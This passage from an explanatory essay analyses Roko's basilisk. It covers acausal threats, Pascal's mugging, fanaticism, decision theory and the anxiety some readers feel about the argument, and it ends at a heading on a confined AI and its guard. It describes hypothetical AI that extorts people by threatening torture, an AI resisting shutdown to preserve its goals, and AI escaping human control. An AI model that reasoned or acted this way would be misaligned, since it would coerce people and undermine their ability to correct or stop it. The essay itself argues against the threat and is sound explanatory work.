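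Targets would be safer if threateners themselves had reason to condemn extortion. Critch argues in *acausal normalcy* that people who think about distant agents worry too much about deals with one particular agent, which may treat them badly. He thinks it is more useful to ask which norms a great many civilisations would support after reflection. He expects these to include respecting boundaries, such as skin, fences, firewalls and national borders, by not crossing them without consent. On this view, aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth, and a superintelligence that tortured people to influence their choices would be committing an extreme violation.

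Critch uses a short result called Payor's lemma to address the apparent circularity of saying that everyone supports a norm because everyone else would. Let *x* be the statement that a group upholds some norm. Suppose it is provable that the group will uphold the norm if its members can prove the conditional "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true." If *x* were provable, this conditional would be provable too, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is. By the supposition, the group would then uphold the norm, so *x* would be true. This proves the conditional. Since the group's members can follow the same reasoning, they can prove the conditional too, and so they uphold the norm.

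The lemma shows how agents can agree on a norm without simulating each other forever, but the norm needn't be a good one. Agents could also agree to punish people who refuse to help, if they were disposed to adopt that norm on the same terms. The case against extortion therefore rests on Critch's claim that reflective civilisations would favour respect for boundaries, and he defers a full defence of that claim. Yudkowsky similarly thinks sane agents would oppose anyone who threatens to do the opposite of what others value, because they wouldn't want to live in a world where people routinely bargained that way.

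Even if such norms exist, they may not protect humans. A commenter on Critch's post argued that humanity is so unprepared that existing norms are unlikely to affect what happens to it. Critch doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey the norms he describes. Another commenter suggested that more powerful agents gain less from cooperating, although even a very powerful agent may be unsure whether something stronger exists. Human norms about weaker beings are mixed evidence, since people protect infants, who can't bargain, but many don't protect the animals they eat in the same way.

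### People who never made a commitment

Functional decision theorists don't have to commit to refusing in advance, because they act as they would have committed to act. Most people don't follow any decision theory, and few have considered how they would respond to an acausal threat, but this needn't make them easier to threaten. Whether a threat is worth making depends on how people would actually respond, so someone who hears about the basilisk and carries on as before has refused as effectively as someone who swore never to give in.

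But one person's refusal may not protect them if others give in. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in the earlier example help out of fear, and the AI has to apply a single policy to everyone. Punishing is then worthwhile for the AI, so it will punish the 50 who refused, including any who had firmly resolved to refuse. An AI that could set a separate policy for each person would have no reason to punish the firm refusers. But to identify them, it would have to know how each person would have responded to a different policy, and it could seldom learn this from records of what people did.

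This difficulty doesn't affect the objection that a forum reader's expectations don't depend on the AI's decision. That objection holds even if everyone is too frightened to refuse.

If this objection fails and human reasoning is loosely connected to the AI's after all, a real policy of punishment could bring the AI slightly more help. Refusal would then be useful, because a widespread habit of ignoring such threats would help keep that gain small. Refusal would matter much more between AIs that can read each other's programs, where a threat could be credible and a target's policy could be visible before anyone made the threat. People reading about the basilisk today are not in that position, and those who can't bring themselves to promise to refuse are in no extra danger.

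## Very small probabilities of very great harm

The objections so far give strong reasons to doubt that a future AI would punish people for choices they made before it existed, but they don't show that the probability is zero. A defender of the basilisk can therefore argue that if the punishment is terrible enough, even a tiny chance of it outweighs whatever people would give up by helping.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

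The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal applied this reasoning to belief in God. A believer gives up some worldly pleasures and gains an infinite reward if God exists. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so belief has the higher expected value however unlikely God is. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. If such a god is also possible, disbelief has infinite expected value too, and the calculation no longer favours belief.

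Yudkowsky wanted a version without infinities. In his, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are shorthand for repeated operations. 3↑↑3 is already more than 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The stranger's number is unimaginably larger still, but it takes only a few symbols to write.

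A common formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit (binary digit) needed to describe it, so a hypothesis that needs 20 more bits is about a million times less probable. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considers a stranger who offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the stranger's story takes more than 332 bits to describe, its probability is less than about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which cancels out the size of the offer. But the stranger can just as easily offer to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and nobody could plausibly claim that this story takes 10¹⁰⁰ bits to describe.

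*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth as much to Pascal as one happy day. Pascal turns down several offers of money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and would keep any promise he made at 1 in 10 quadrillion.

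| Mugger's offer | Pascal's probability that he delivers | Expected return, in happy days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the money | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 quadrillion happy days | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 |
| 1,000 quadrillion happy days | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 100 |

The last offer is worth 99 more happy days than the wallet, so Pascal hands the wallet over. He reasoned better earlier, when the mugger offered 2,000 times the money and Pascal answered that so large a repayment was much less likely than a small one. His mistake may have been to give a single probability for any promise and then let the mugger choose the promise.

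The same calculation works for the basilisk. Suppose the punishment would be 10¹⁸ times as bad as the sacrifice needed to help the AI, and someone thinks helping would lower the probability of punishment by 1 in 10¹⁵. Helping then prevents an expected harm 1,000 times as large as the sacrifice. If a critic argues that helping lowers the probability by only 1 in 10²⁰, the defender only has to imagine a punishment a million times worse, and the expected harm prevented again exceeds the sacrifice.

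### Ways of refusing the mugger

One response is that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. If nothing could be more than a million times as bad as the sacrifice, nobody should make the sacrifice to remove a danger of less than one in a million. But Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that badness has a limit, since further years of a bad life don't seem to get less bad. A limit also leads to strange choices. Suppose 1,000 years of torture is already 99.9% as bad as anything can be. Someone facing either a 50.1% chance of 1,000 years or a 50% chance of a trillion years would then choose the chance of a trillion years, to avoid a tenth of a percentage point of extra risk.

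People could instead ignore any probability below some threshold, as the naturalist Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century. But one can divide almost any danger into parts that fall below the threshold. If someone faces two million rare causes of death, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the total danger is about 20%. A person who ignored every probability below 1 in a million would do nothing about it unless they had a rule for grouping the causes. People already ignore too much risk. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

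The philosopher Bradley Monton has a better argument for ignoring tiny probabilities. Maximising expected value works well for someone who faces the same kind of gamble repeatedly, but nobody lives long enough to face one-in-a-quadrillion gambles often enough to expect to win one. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when people choose for their own benefit. He thinks it is weaker in ethics, because many people's choices together determine how well the world goes. Monton's argument works best for self-interested choices, such as how to act on a fear of being punished by an AI.

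The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of a claim should fall as its stakes rise. If a single choice decides the fate of a billion people, at most a few people in that billion can be making it. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore put the chance of being in that position at about one in a billion. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. A mugger who multiplies the number of victims by a million makes his story a million times less likely, so he gains nothing by exaggerating and has to offer evidence.

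But the penalty can be too strong for any evidence to overcome. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger tears open the sky to show that his powers are real. The person he asks for five dollars still refuses to believe that the money could save a googolplex of lives, because no human experience could be strong enough evidence to outweigh such a small starting probability. By the same reasoning, a physicist would have to reject simple equations that fitted every observation if they implied that humanity could one day support a googolplex of people. Yudkowsky found this unsatisfactory but couldn't think of a better way to set the starting probabilities.

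The difficulty arises only with extraordinarily large numbers. By his rough figures, people alive today may affect 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life, and the starting probability of being in that position is about 1 in 10⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome odds that low, and the eyes take in far more than that every second. The leverage penalty also doesn't clearly apply to the basilisk, which might threaten just one person with an extremely long punishment. To cover that case, Hanson's reasoning would have to count centuries of experience instead of people.

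The forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It calls this the most promising way to justify keeping the wallet, but says that such confidence wouldn't rule out every long-shot gamble.

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should give less weight to estimates that rest on little evidence. Suppose someone expects actions of a certain kind to do about 0 units of good, with a typical variation of *s*. A rough calculation then says that one of these actions would do *x* units of good, with a typical error of *e*. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is

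*x* × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²).

With *s* = 10 and both *x* and *e* equal to 1,000, the combined estimate is only about 0.1. If *x* and *e* are both a million, it falls to 0.0001. A more extreme claim therefore counts for less, as long as its error grows with its size. This result assumes a bell curve, in which extreme values are exceedingly rare. If they are more common, a huge estimate counts for more. Someone who relied too heavily on this method might also dismiss a sound warning about an unprecedented disaster.

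### The case for following tiny probabilities

Some philosophers think that refusing to act on tiny probabilities is worse than acting on them. Beckstead and Thomas give an example of where acting on them can lead. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. He keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

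Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices has at least one of three faults: timidity, recklessness or intransitivity. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes right to reject an enormous increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of winning it. Under a reckless theory, it is right to give up a guaranteed good for a minute chance of a sufficiently large one. Under an intransitive theory, one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

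The same problem arises for suffering. A 99.9% chance of 10 years of suffering seems worse than the certainty of one year, a slightly smaller chance of 100 years seems worse still, and so on. If each step is right, a person should accept the certainty of one year of suffering to avoid an almost unimaginably long period of it, even if the chance of that longer period is less than one in 10²¹. This conclusion would strongly support the argument for the basilisk.

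Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that any chance of a large enough prize, however tiny, is better than a modest certain benefit. He argues that rejecting it has worse consequences than accepting it. For example, if there is a limit to the total value of good lives, the value of saving more lives depends on how many good lives there have already been. Someone choosing between two charities might then need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, though neither charity can affect them. People who reject fanaticism may also prefer a safe option to a risky one while knowing that learning the facts of ancient history would reverse their preference, whatever those facts were.

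Tarsney (2024) argues in *Against anti‐fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism, taken in full generality, conflict with three plausible principles, including that rankings should not be circular. But Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by Wilkinson's argument about learning more or by a related argument from Beckstead and Thomas, because the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism itself.

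Fanaticism also leads to paradoxes. Suppose a ticket pays 2 happy years if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible outcomes adds one year to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Whatever the ticket paid, a person who maximises expected value would trade it for another identical ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories in general have problems of this kind.

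A defender of the basilisk can therefore fairly point out that philosophers have no agreed reason for turning the mugger away, although nearly all of them would. But a fanatic has to consider every tiny probability of enormous harm, including the chance that an AI will punish people for helping.

### Threats that point in opposite directions

Suppose that another possible AI would punish anyone who had helped the basilisk. Let *r* be the probability that a person suffers the punishment if they refuse to help, *s* the probability if they help, *H* the harm of the punishment and *c* the sacrifice involved in helping. Helping is then the better choice only if

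(*r* − *s*)*H* > *c*.

With *H* = 10¹⁸ and *c* = 1, here is what helping is worth:

| Probability if they refuse (*r*) | Probability if they help (*s*) | Expected benefit of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 999 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | −1 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 2 in 10¹⁵ | −1,001 |

Making the punishment worse makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't tell anyone which it is.

Such possibilities are unlikely to cancel out exactly, though critics often say they do. *Pascal's Mugging* points out that with stakes this large, any small difference that remains will dominate the calculation. A commenter on that post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely instead of less. Another answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

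This is a reasonable answer about a mugger, although someone who tells an outrageous story to get money may not deserve much trust. It doesn't support the basilisk argument, because no future AI has said anything. Roko and later writers made the demand on its behalf.

### Whether wanting to exist settles the matter

The LessWrong user who asked in 2026 for one clear reason not to worry accepted that opposite possibilities might cancel out in Bostrom's story. But the user argued that an AI is different because it probably will come to exist and will want to exist. On this argument, people have more reason to expect an AI that punishes those who don't help than one that rewards them for not helping or punishes people at random.

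An AI can have a reason to survive without having a reason to want to have been created, and the basilisk needs the second reason. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes the widely discussed view that a sufficiently intelligent AI would try to survive whatever its final goal was, because it could usually do more for that goal by surviving. For example, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. But if another AI would have made just as many paperclips, the paperclip AI would gain nothing from having been the one that people built.

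Even if every AI did want people to have created it, its rivals would want the same for themselves. Suppose ten possible AIs are equally likely to take control, and the one that does has a small probability *ε* of punishing people, with a penalty of 1 for those who helped none of them and *h* for those who helped a rival. A person who helps none has an expected penalty of *ε*. A person who helps one escapes punishment if that one wins, so their expected penalty is 0.9*εh*. Helping is better only if *h* is below about 1.11, so if the AIs punish a rival's helpers just 12% more harshly than bystanders, it is safer to help none.

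If one AI had a 60% chance of winning, helping it would be better as long as *h* was below 2.5. So a defender who knew which AI was likely to win, and how it would treat its rivals' helpers, could have a case for helping it. Nobody knows either, and we can't infer them from an AI's wanting to exist.

It is also unclear what help the AI would want. The 2026 post that restated the basilisk recommends speeding up AI development in general. That would suit an AI whose developers were already ahead, but one whose developers were behind would gain more from a delay that let them catch up. An AI that only a slow and careful project could produce would also want people to slow down, and might see those who rushed as having nearly prevented its existence.

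Wanting to exist doesn't imply a willingness to punish people either. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could make its threats believable by changing its own goals so that it hated to break its word. They argue that this would normally be worthwhile only if the AI cared how others would treat it and others could at least partly observe the change. People who lived before the AI couldn't observe the change, and an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have little reason to care how others treated it. A defender could still appeal to a logical decision theory, but that appeal needs a link between human predictions and the AI's policy, and wanting to exist doesn't provide one.

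The user also suggested that the fame of Roko's post might make its demand the natural one for future AIs to settle on. Similarly, two people who have to meet in a strange city without arranging a place may both go to its best-known landmark. Fame could explain why an AI that had already decided to threaten people chose this demand, but it doesn't make an AI more likely to threaten anyone. Also, "help to create me" is a different demand for each AI that makes it, since "me" refers to a different AI each time.

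There can also be reasons to expect opposing threats. Someone in the same discussion claimed to be committed to opposing agents who threaten to do what others most dislike, and anyone who supports such agents. They argued that many agents could agree on a general rule against these threats more easily than on any particular demand, because the rule is simpler. A superintelligence that enforced the rule might penalise people who gave in to the basilisk. The user found the idea slightly reassuring but worried that humans might create an AI that no such agreement could constrain. Nobody has shown that such an enforcer is likely, but the case for it is about as good as the case for the basilisk.

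### The chance that the reasoning is mistaken

Someone might hope to escape all this by proving that acausal threats don't work. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a very good argument can't push a probability all the way down to zero. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

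P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe. The overall probability is then about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a modest estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the probability of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, two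 researchers found a gap in the analysis. It had relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

Arguments against the basilisk are less secure than particle physics. Nate Soares may be right that a superintelligence could make the relevant probability lower than 1 in 10²⁴, but anyone who relies on his judgement has to allow a far greater chance that he is wrong. Separate arguments help, because the basilisk then works only if they all fail. If three independent objections each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The objections about prediction, bluffing and refusal aren't fully independent, since a mistake about decision theory could undermine all three.

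A defender can therefore insist that nobody should give the basilisk a probability of 1 in 10²⁴. But the same limit applies to opposed threats. Suppose the critics are wrong and acausal threats do work. It would then be more likely that the basilisk punishes people for refusing, but also that a rival punishes them for helping. If both probabilities rose from about one in a billion to about one in a million, the difference between them could still be zero or favour either side. The choice depends on that difference, and the chance of a mistake sets no lower limit on it, even though it keeps each probability from being extremely small.

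Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry about their own argument, which might seem to imply that nobody should ever drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the expected losses balance. A defender could object that the basilisk is different because there is at least a story about how refusing leads to harm, but there is also a story about how helping leads to harm, and it relies on the same kind of reasoning.

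A tiny credence in the basilisk is therefore no reason to help it unless there is evidence that helping lowers the total probability of punishment. A fanatic should want this evidence more than anyone, because with such enormous stakes, helping would be a disastrous mistake if it raised that probability.

Speeding up AI development also carries ordinary risks, and concern about them is not a Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the comparison because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. *Pascal's Muggle* also criticizes people for calling any high-stakes proposal a Pascal's mugging, whatever its probability. Someone who rushed AI development to placate the basilisk could increase the chance of a disaster that was already likelier than the basilisk's punishment, for the sake of protection that might not exist.

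## Being disturbed by an argument and having evidence for it

A person can be frightened by the basilisk and unable to refute it, yet have no evidence for its conclusion. Similarly, an airline passenger may feel terrified during turbulence and be unable to explain why the wings won't snap, but have no evidence that the aircraft is in trouble. Fear is an emotional state, and whether someone can refute an argument depends on what they know and how well they argue. Evidence for the basilisk's conclusion would be something that is more likely to happen if a future AI will punish people than if it won't.

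Fear can be evidence of danger. A driver who feels uneasy on a bend may have half-noticed ice on the road, and drivers feel this way more often on icy roads than on dry ones. But a forum post about a future AI is just as frightening whether or not the AI will ever punish anyone, so by Bayes' rule the fear doesn't change the odds that it will. A reader's failure to find a reply to the post, like the critics' failure to agree on one, is at best weak evidence that the AI will punish people.

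### Inferring danger from anxiety

Psychologists use the terms emotional reasoning and ex-consequentia reasoning for treating a feeling as information about the world. Someone who reasons this way concludes from their own anxiety that there must be something to fear. Gangemi, Dahò and Mancini (2021), in *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology*, describe the first clinical experiments on it, which Arntz and colleagues published in 1995. Participants imagined themselves in scenes such as a ride in a crowded lift and rated how dangerous each one was. Every scene had four possible endings:

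| | Calm reaction | Anxious reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Safe situation | An attractive passenger falls into the participant's arms, and the participant smiles | The participant suddenly becomes very anxious |
| Dangerous situation | The lift sticks and two people faint, one of them into the participant's arms, and the participant smiles | The lift sticks, two people faint, and the participant suddenly becomes very anxious |

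Patients with anxiety disorders gave higher danger ratings when the ending mentioned anxiety, even in scenes unrelated to their own disorder. The 24 participants without a disorder relied mainly on what had happened in the lift. Arntz and colleagues suggested that taking anxiety as a sign of danger could keep an anxiety disorder going, because it gives a person more to be anxious about.

*Feelings-As-Embodied Information* offers another explanation. Participants were asked to imagine that the events were happening to them, and anxious patients may have imagined the anxious feelings more vividly.

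Later results are mixed. *Is there evidence that emotional reasoning processing underlies emotional disorders in adults?* (Paredes-Mealla, Martínez-Borba and colleagues, 2022) found only nine eligible articles, five of which relied on students or other people with mild symptoms. In one of the nine, Engelhard and colleagues interviewed 30 Vietnam veterans by telephone. The 15 with post-traumatic stress disorder inferred danger from anxiety and intrusive memories, while the other 15 inferred it only from objective signs. But Berle and Moulds found no difference in how 34 people with many symptoms of anxiety and 44 with few rated an anxiety-related scene. Lommen and colleagues also found some emotional reasoning in healthy people.

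The review concludes that emotional reasoning plays a part in several anxiety disorders, but that the evidence for its role in depression is much weaker. It also notes that nobody has systematically validated the written scenes, and that people may judge real situations differently. None of these experiments involved arguments about AI. The results make it plausible that some people take their fear of the basilisk as a sign that it is real, but they don't show how many people do.

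Guilt may have a similar effect. In one experiment, 120 people wrote about an event that had made them feel guilty or anxious, or about a neutral one. They then imagined sitting in a pub and realising that they might not have checked the shutters at home. The guilt group thought a burglary was more likely and would be more serious than the anxiety group did, although their guilt had nothing to do with the house. Roko was writing for donors who already worried that they weren't giving enough. Guilt could have made his threat seem more likely to some of them, though nobody has tested this.

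### Treating a possibility as a probability

A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may see that a door is locked and still feel that it could be open because locks sometimes fail. *Inference Based Cognitive Therapy* (Aardema, 2026) attributes this kind of doubt to inferential confusion, in which people treat something they have imagined as a sign of how things are. The idea seems to fit someone who imagines an AI that punishes people and comes to feel that they have detected one.

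*Exploring the relationship between context and obsessions in individuals with obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports a study of 557 non-clinical participants. They read ten short scenes on themes such as contamination and aggression, with each theme appearing once with direct evidence that something was wrong and once without. The scenes with evidence provoked more unwanted thoughts overall, but reactions to the scenes without evidence predicted OCD symptoms. People who scored higher on an inferential confusion questionnaire also found the scenes without evidence more distressing. These last two findings are correlations, so they don't show that inferential confusion causes OCD symptoms.

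A more direct test did not support the hypothesis. In earlier experiments, the facts that participants received suggested safety and the mere possibilities suggested danger, so patients who gave the possibilities more weight might have been reacting to danger, however speculative it was. *An experimental re-examination* (2015) gave 40 people with OCD and 40 without it both the original task and a version with the facts suggesting danger and the possibilities suggesting safety. Both groups changed their estimates in response to what they read. Myers and Abramowitz (2025), in *Unpacking inferential confusion*, accept that the questionnaires give consistent scores but question how well researchers have defined what the questionnaires measure.

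Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even to people with no disorder. In an experiment that John Carroll published in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election thought a Carter victory was more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Many accounts of the basilisk describe the punishment in detail, which encourages readers to imagine it. The detail makes the prediction easier to picture but less probable. An AI that rebuilds a donor's childhood home and torments a copy of the donor there can't be more likely than an AI that punishes people in some unspecified way, because the first is only one way for the second to happen.

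Strong emotion can also make people give little weight to probability, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. One of his examples is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a painful electric shock or a $20 penalty.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Typical payment to avoid the shock | Typical payment to avoid the penalty |
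|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 | $1 |
| 99% | $10 | $18 |

The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid it. Someone picturing torture may likewise feel much the same about a 1 in 100 chance of it as about a 1 in a trillion chance. Neglecting probability in this way is different from fanaticism, because a fanatic does multiply the harm by its probability.

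### People troubled by the argument

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that about once a month, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user worried about the basilisk or a similar threat. In the past, other users often explained why there was nothing to fear, and the person would reply with a special case that the explanation hadn't covered. Raemon, who wrote the post, came to think that no explanation really satisfies these people. His impression is that many are caught in a loop where thinking about the threat keeps them anxious.

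One commenter on the post had been thinking about the subject for about ten months and felt stuck after reading page after page about it. Raemon had quoted Critch partly to give anxious readers something more constructive to think about, but the commenter said Critch's view made the idea "a bit more scary".

The moderators' experience probably makes explanation look less useful than it is, because people who are satisfied by the first answer they read have no reason to write to the forum. Raemon says he doesn't know what works and has never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. He also knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and live normally without fearing extortion, so understanding the theory doesn't always make people afraid.

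Research on OCD suggests one reason why good explanations might fail to reassure people. *The metacognitive paradox of OCD* compared 31 patients with 30 people who had no psychiatric diagnosis. The patients were less confident overall, but their confidence tracked the evidence more closely. Some people may therefore understand an argument and still feel unsure of its conclusion. This is only an analogy, because being frightened by the basilisk doesn't mean a person has OCD.

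Persistent distress of this kind is a good reason to see a doctor or therapist about anxiety. Raemon recommends this too, along with sleep, exercise and time with friends. He guesses that more than 30% of people whose distress lasts over a month have symptoms of anxiety or depression that call for medical treatment. He isn't a clinician, but there is better evidence that treatment can help. Paredes-Mealla and colleagues describe 36 patients, many with several disorders, whose anxiety and depression both improved during a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have improved without treatment. Only one of the six measures of emotional reasoning fell, which suggests that people can feel better before they stop treating anxiety as a sign of danger. A commenter on Raemon's post points out that a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal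 trade to help someone who is anxious about it.

Another commenter objected that telling people to move on is not an argument. This is true, and whether someone feels frightened or calm doesn't show whether the basilisk argument is correct. But people can leave a question alone without settling it. Raemon compares the urge to keep studying the subject with wanting to text a former partner at two in the morning. Acting on it might occasionally be a good idea, but probably only once the urge has weakened.

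The best-known case of someone troubled by these ideas is Ziz LaSota, the blogger associated with the Zizians. The New York Times reported on LaSota's preoccupation with the basilisk in 2025, quoting a blog post in which LaSota described coming to expect torture "by a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s". But LaSota expected to be punished for continuing to try to save the world, whereas Roko's AI would punish people for doing too little. The fear was just as extreme even though the supposed demand was almost the opposite, so the strength of the fear doesn't show what any future AI would want.

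Prosecutors have accused several people associated with the Zizians of violent crimes. LaSota's preoccupation with the basilisk doesn't establish that it caused any of the alleged crimes. The group had many other unusual beliefs, and most people who have read about the basilisk have never hurt anyone because of it. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, told the newspaper that she saw a wider problem in the belief that AI will either create a utopia or kill everybody. She thought this belief was already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

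### Why Yudkowsky deleted the post

Some outsiders saw the deletion of Roko's post as a sign that LessWrong took the threat seriously. A few months later, an anonymous editor added a passage about it to RationalWiki's article on the forum. The passage claimed that users thought the idea was too dangerous to discuss, followed by "Yes they really do believe that."

Yudkowsky had given them some reason to think so. In his angry reply to Roko, he wrote that he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. He also wrote that Roko had potentially increased that motive, but he doubted that anybody foolish enough to think about such an AI in detail knew enough to be in danger.

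He later explained that he had never thought Roko's version was right. He was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured would immediately publish it. He also feared that some variant he hadn't thought of might work, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. He said this was enough reason to delete the post, however unlikely the danger was. He conceded that he should have made clear at the time that he didn't agree with Roko.

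Yudkowsky gave this explanation after years of ridicule, so he had an interest in making his reaction look reasonable. It does fit the doubts in his original comment, but that comment also shows that he took the general danger more seriously than his later dismissals of the basilisk might suggest.

Even if the argument had convinced Yudkowsky, he had no private evidence about a future AI. He knew more about timeless decision theory than anyone else, so his opinion of the argument carried some weight, but his deletion of the post was weak evidence of what he thought. Suppose he was certain to delete the post if he knew the threat was real, and 90% likely to delete it if he only feared an unknown variant or wanted to prevent nightmares. The deletion then multiplies the odds that the threat is real by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1.11 to 1,000.

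People may similarly mistake their own precautions for evidence of danger. *Behavior as information* (Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout, 2012) argues that anxious patients take their own avoidance or self-protection as a sign that something is dangerous, even when it is objectively safe. A donor who bought a lottery ticket as Roko suggested might later take the purchase as a sign that there had been something to fear.

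An argument can hurt people even if it is false. Roko wrote that someone at Yudkowsky's institute had suffered terrible nightmares about being punished, and offered this as evidence that such a threat could motivate people. The nightmares support the premise that some people would give in, but have no bearing on whether an AI would carry out the threat. The distress was also a good reason for a moderator to remove the post.

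The ban gave the idea far more publicity than it would otherwise have had. Bostrom warned in a paper on information hazards that the best response is often to carry on as if there were no hazard. Secrecy also makes it harder to reassure people. In 2014 Yudkowsky said he knew of further obstacles to the basilisk that he wouldn't describe, in case his reasoning had a flaw. This could alarm a worried person or comfort a sceptic, but neither could check the reasoning.

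### Dismissing an argument because it is strange

Some people reject the basilisk because it sounds absurd. In Slate, Auerbach repeated a friend's suggestion that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". Even if that described believers accurately, which is doubtful, it wouldn't show that any of the argument's premises is false.

Strange claims are sometimes true. In the eighteenth century, many scholars dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as peasant superstition. In 1803 thousands of stones fell near the French town of L'Aigle, and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went there to examine them and interview witnesses. His report helped persuade scientists that the stories were true. The scholars were right to ask for evidence, since most stories of marvels in the sky were false, but wrong to treat the strangeness of these reports as enough reason to reject them.

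An idea deserves a low starting probability if it seems strange because it conflicts with much of what people already know. An idea can also seem strange because it combines several unfamiliar claims, as the basilisk does, and each claim adds a way for it to be wrong. But an idea may also seem strange because it is new to someone, or because they associate it with people they find odd, and neither makes it less likely to be true. Peter Hurford has argued that people who promote several unusual ideas at once make others less likely to take any of them seriously. Ignoring such people may save time, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

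Raemon faces this problem himself. He thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and he wants people to take that danger seriously while worrying less about acausal extortion. In a discussion below his post, he concedes that many people probably find both arguments "similarly bewildering" at first, and that it isn't clear when someone has thought about either long enough. He says he wishes his post had dealt with this better.

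The two arguments differ in what further investigation can achieve. An AI that escaped human control could kill people who had never heard of it, by ordinary physical means. Some premises behind that worry are about how AI systems pursue goals and respond to attempts to correct them, and researchers can test existing systems for such behaviour. The results might make a catastrophe look more or less likely. They can also suggest better safeguards, which would be useful against many kinds of AI, whatever their goals.

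Such tests can do much less to settle whether the basilisk argument is right. Testing today's systems might show whether some of them make threats, but it wouldn't show that a forum reader's beliefs depend on the decision of an AI that nobody has built. It also wouldn't show which AI will take control or what help it would want. People who have thought further about the basilisk have mostly come up with new versions of the threat, each with its own demand.

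This comparison doesn't show that the arguments for an AI catastrophe are correct. Some of their premises are about machines far more capable than any researchers can test, and a person could reasonably find them unconvincing after studying the evidence. One commenter on Raemon's post notes that the answers to many questions would matter enormously if anybody knew how to make progress on them. Someone can set such a question aside without refuting anything, and return to it if a new result offers a way to make progress.

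## Threats that need no influence on the past

The basilisk has to influence people who made their choices before it existed. An AI that already exists can threaten its target by saying what it wants and what it will do if the target refuses. The target hasn't chosen yet, so the AI can gain if the target believes the threat.

### A confined AI and its guard

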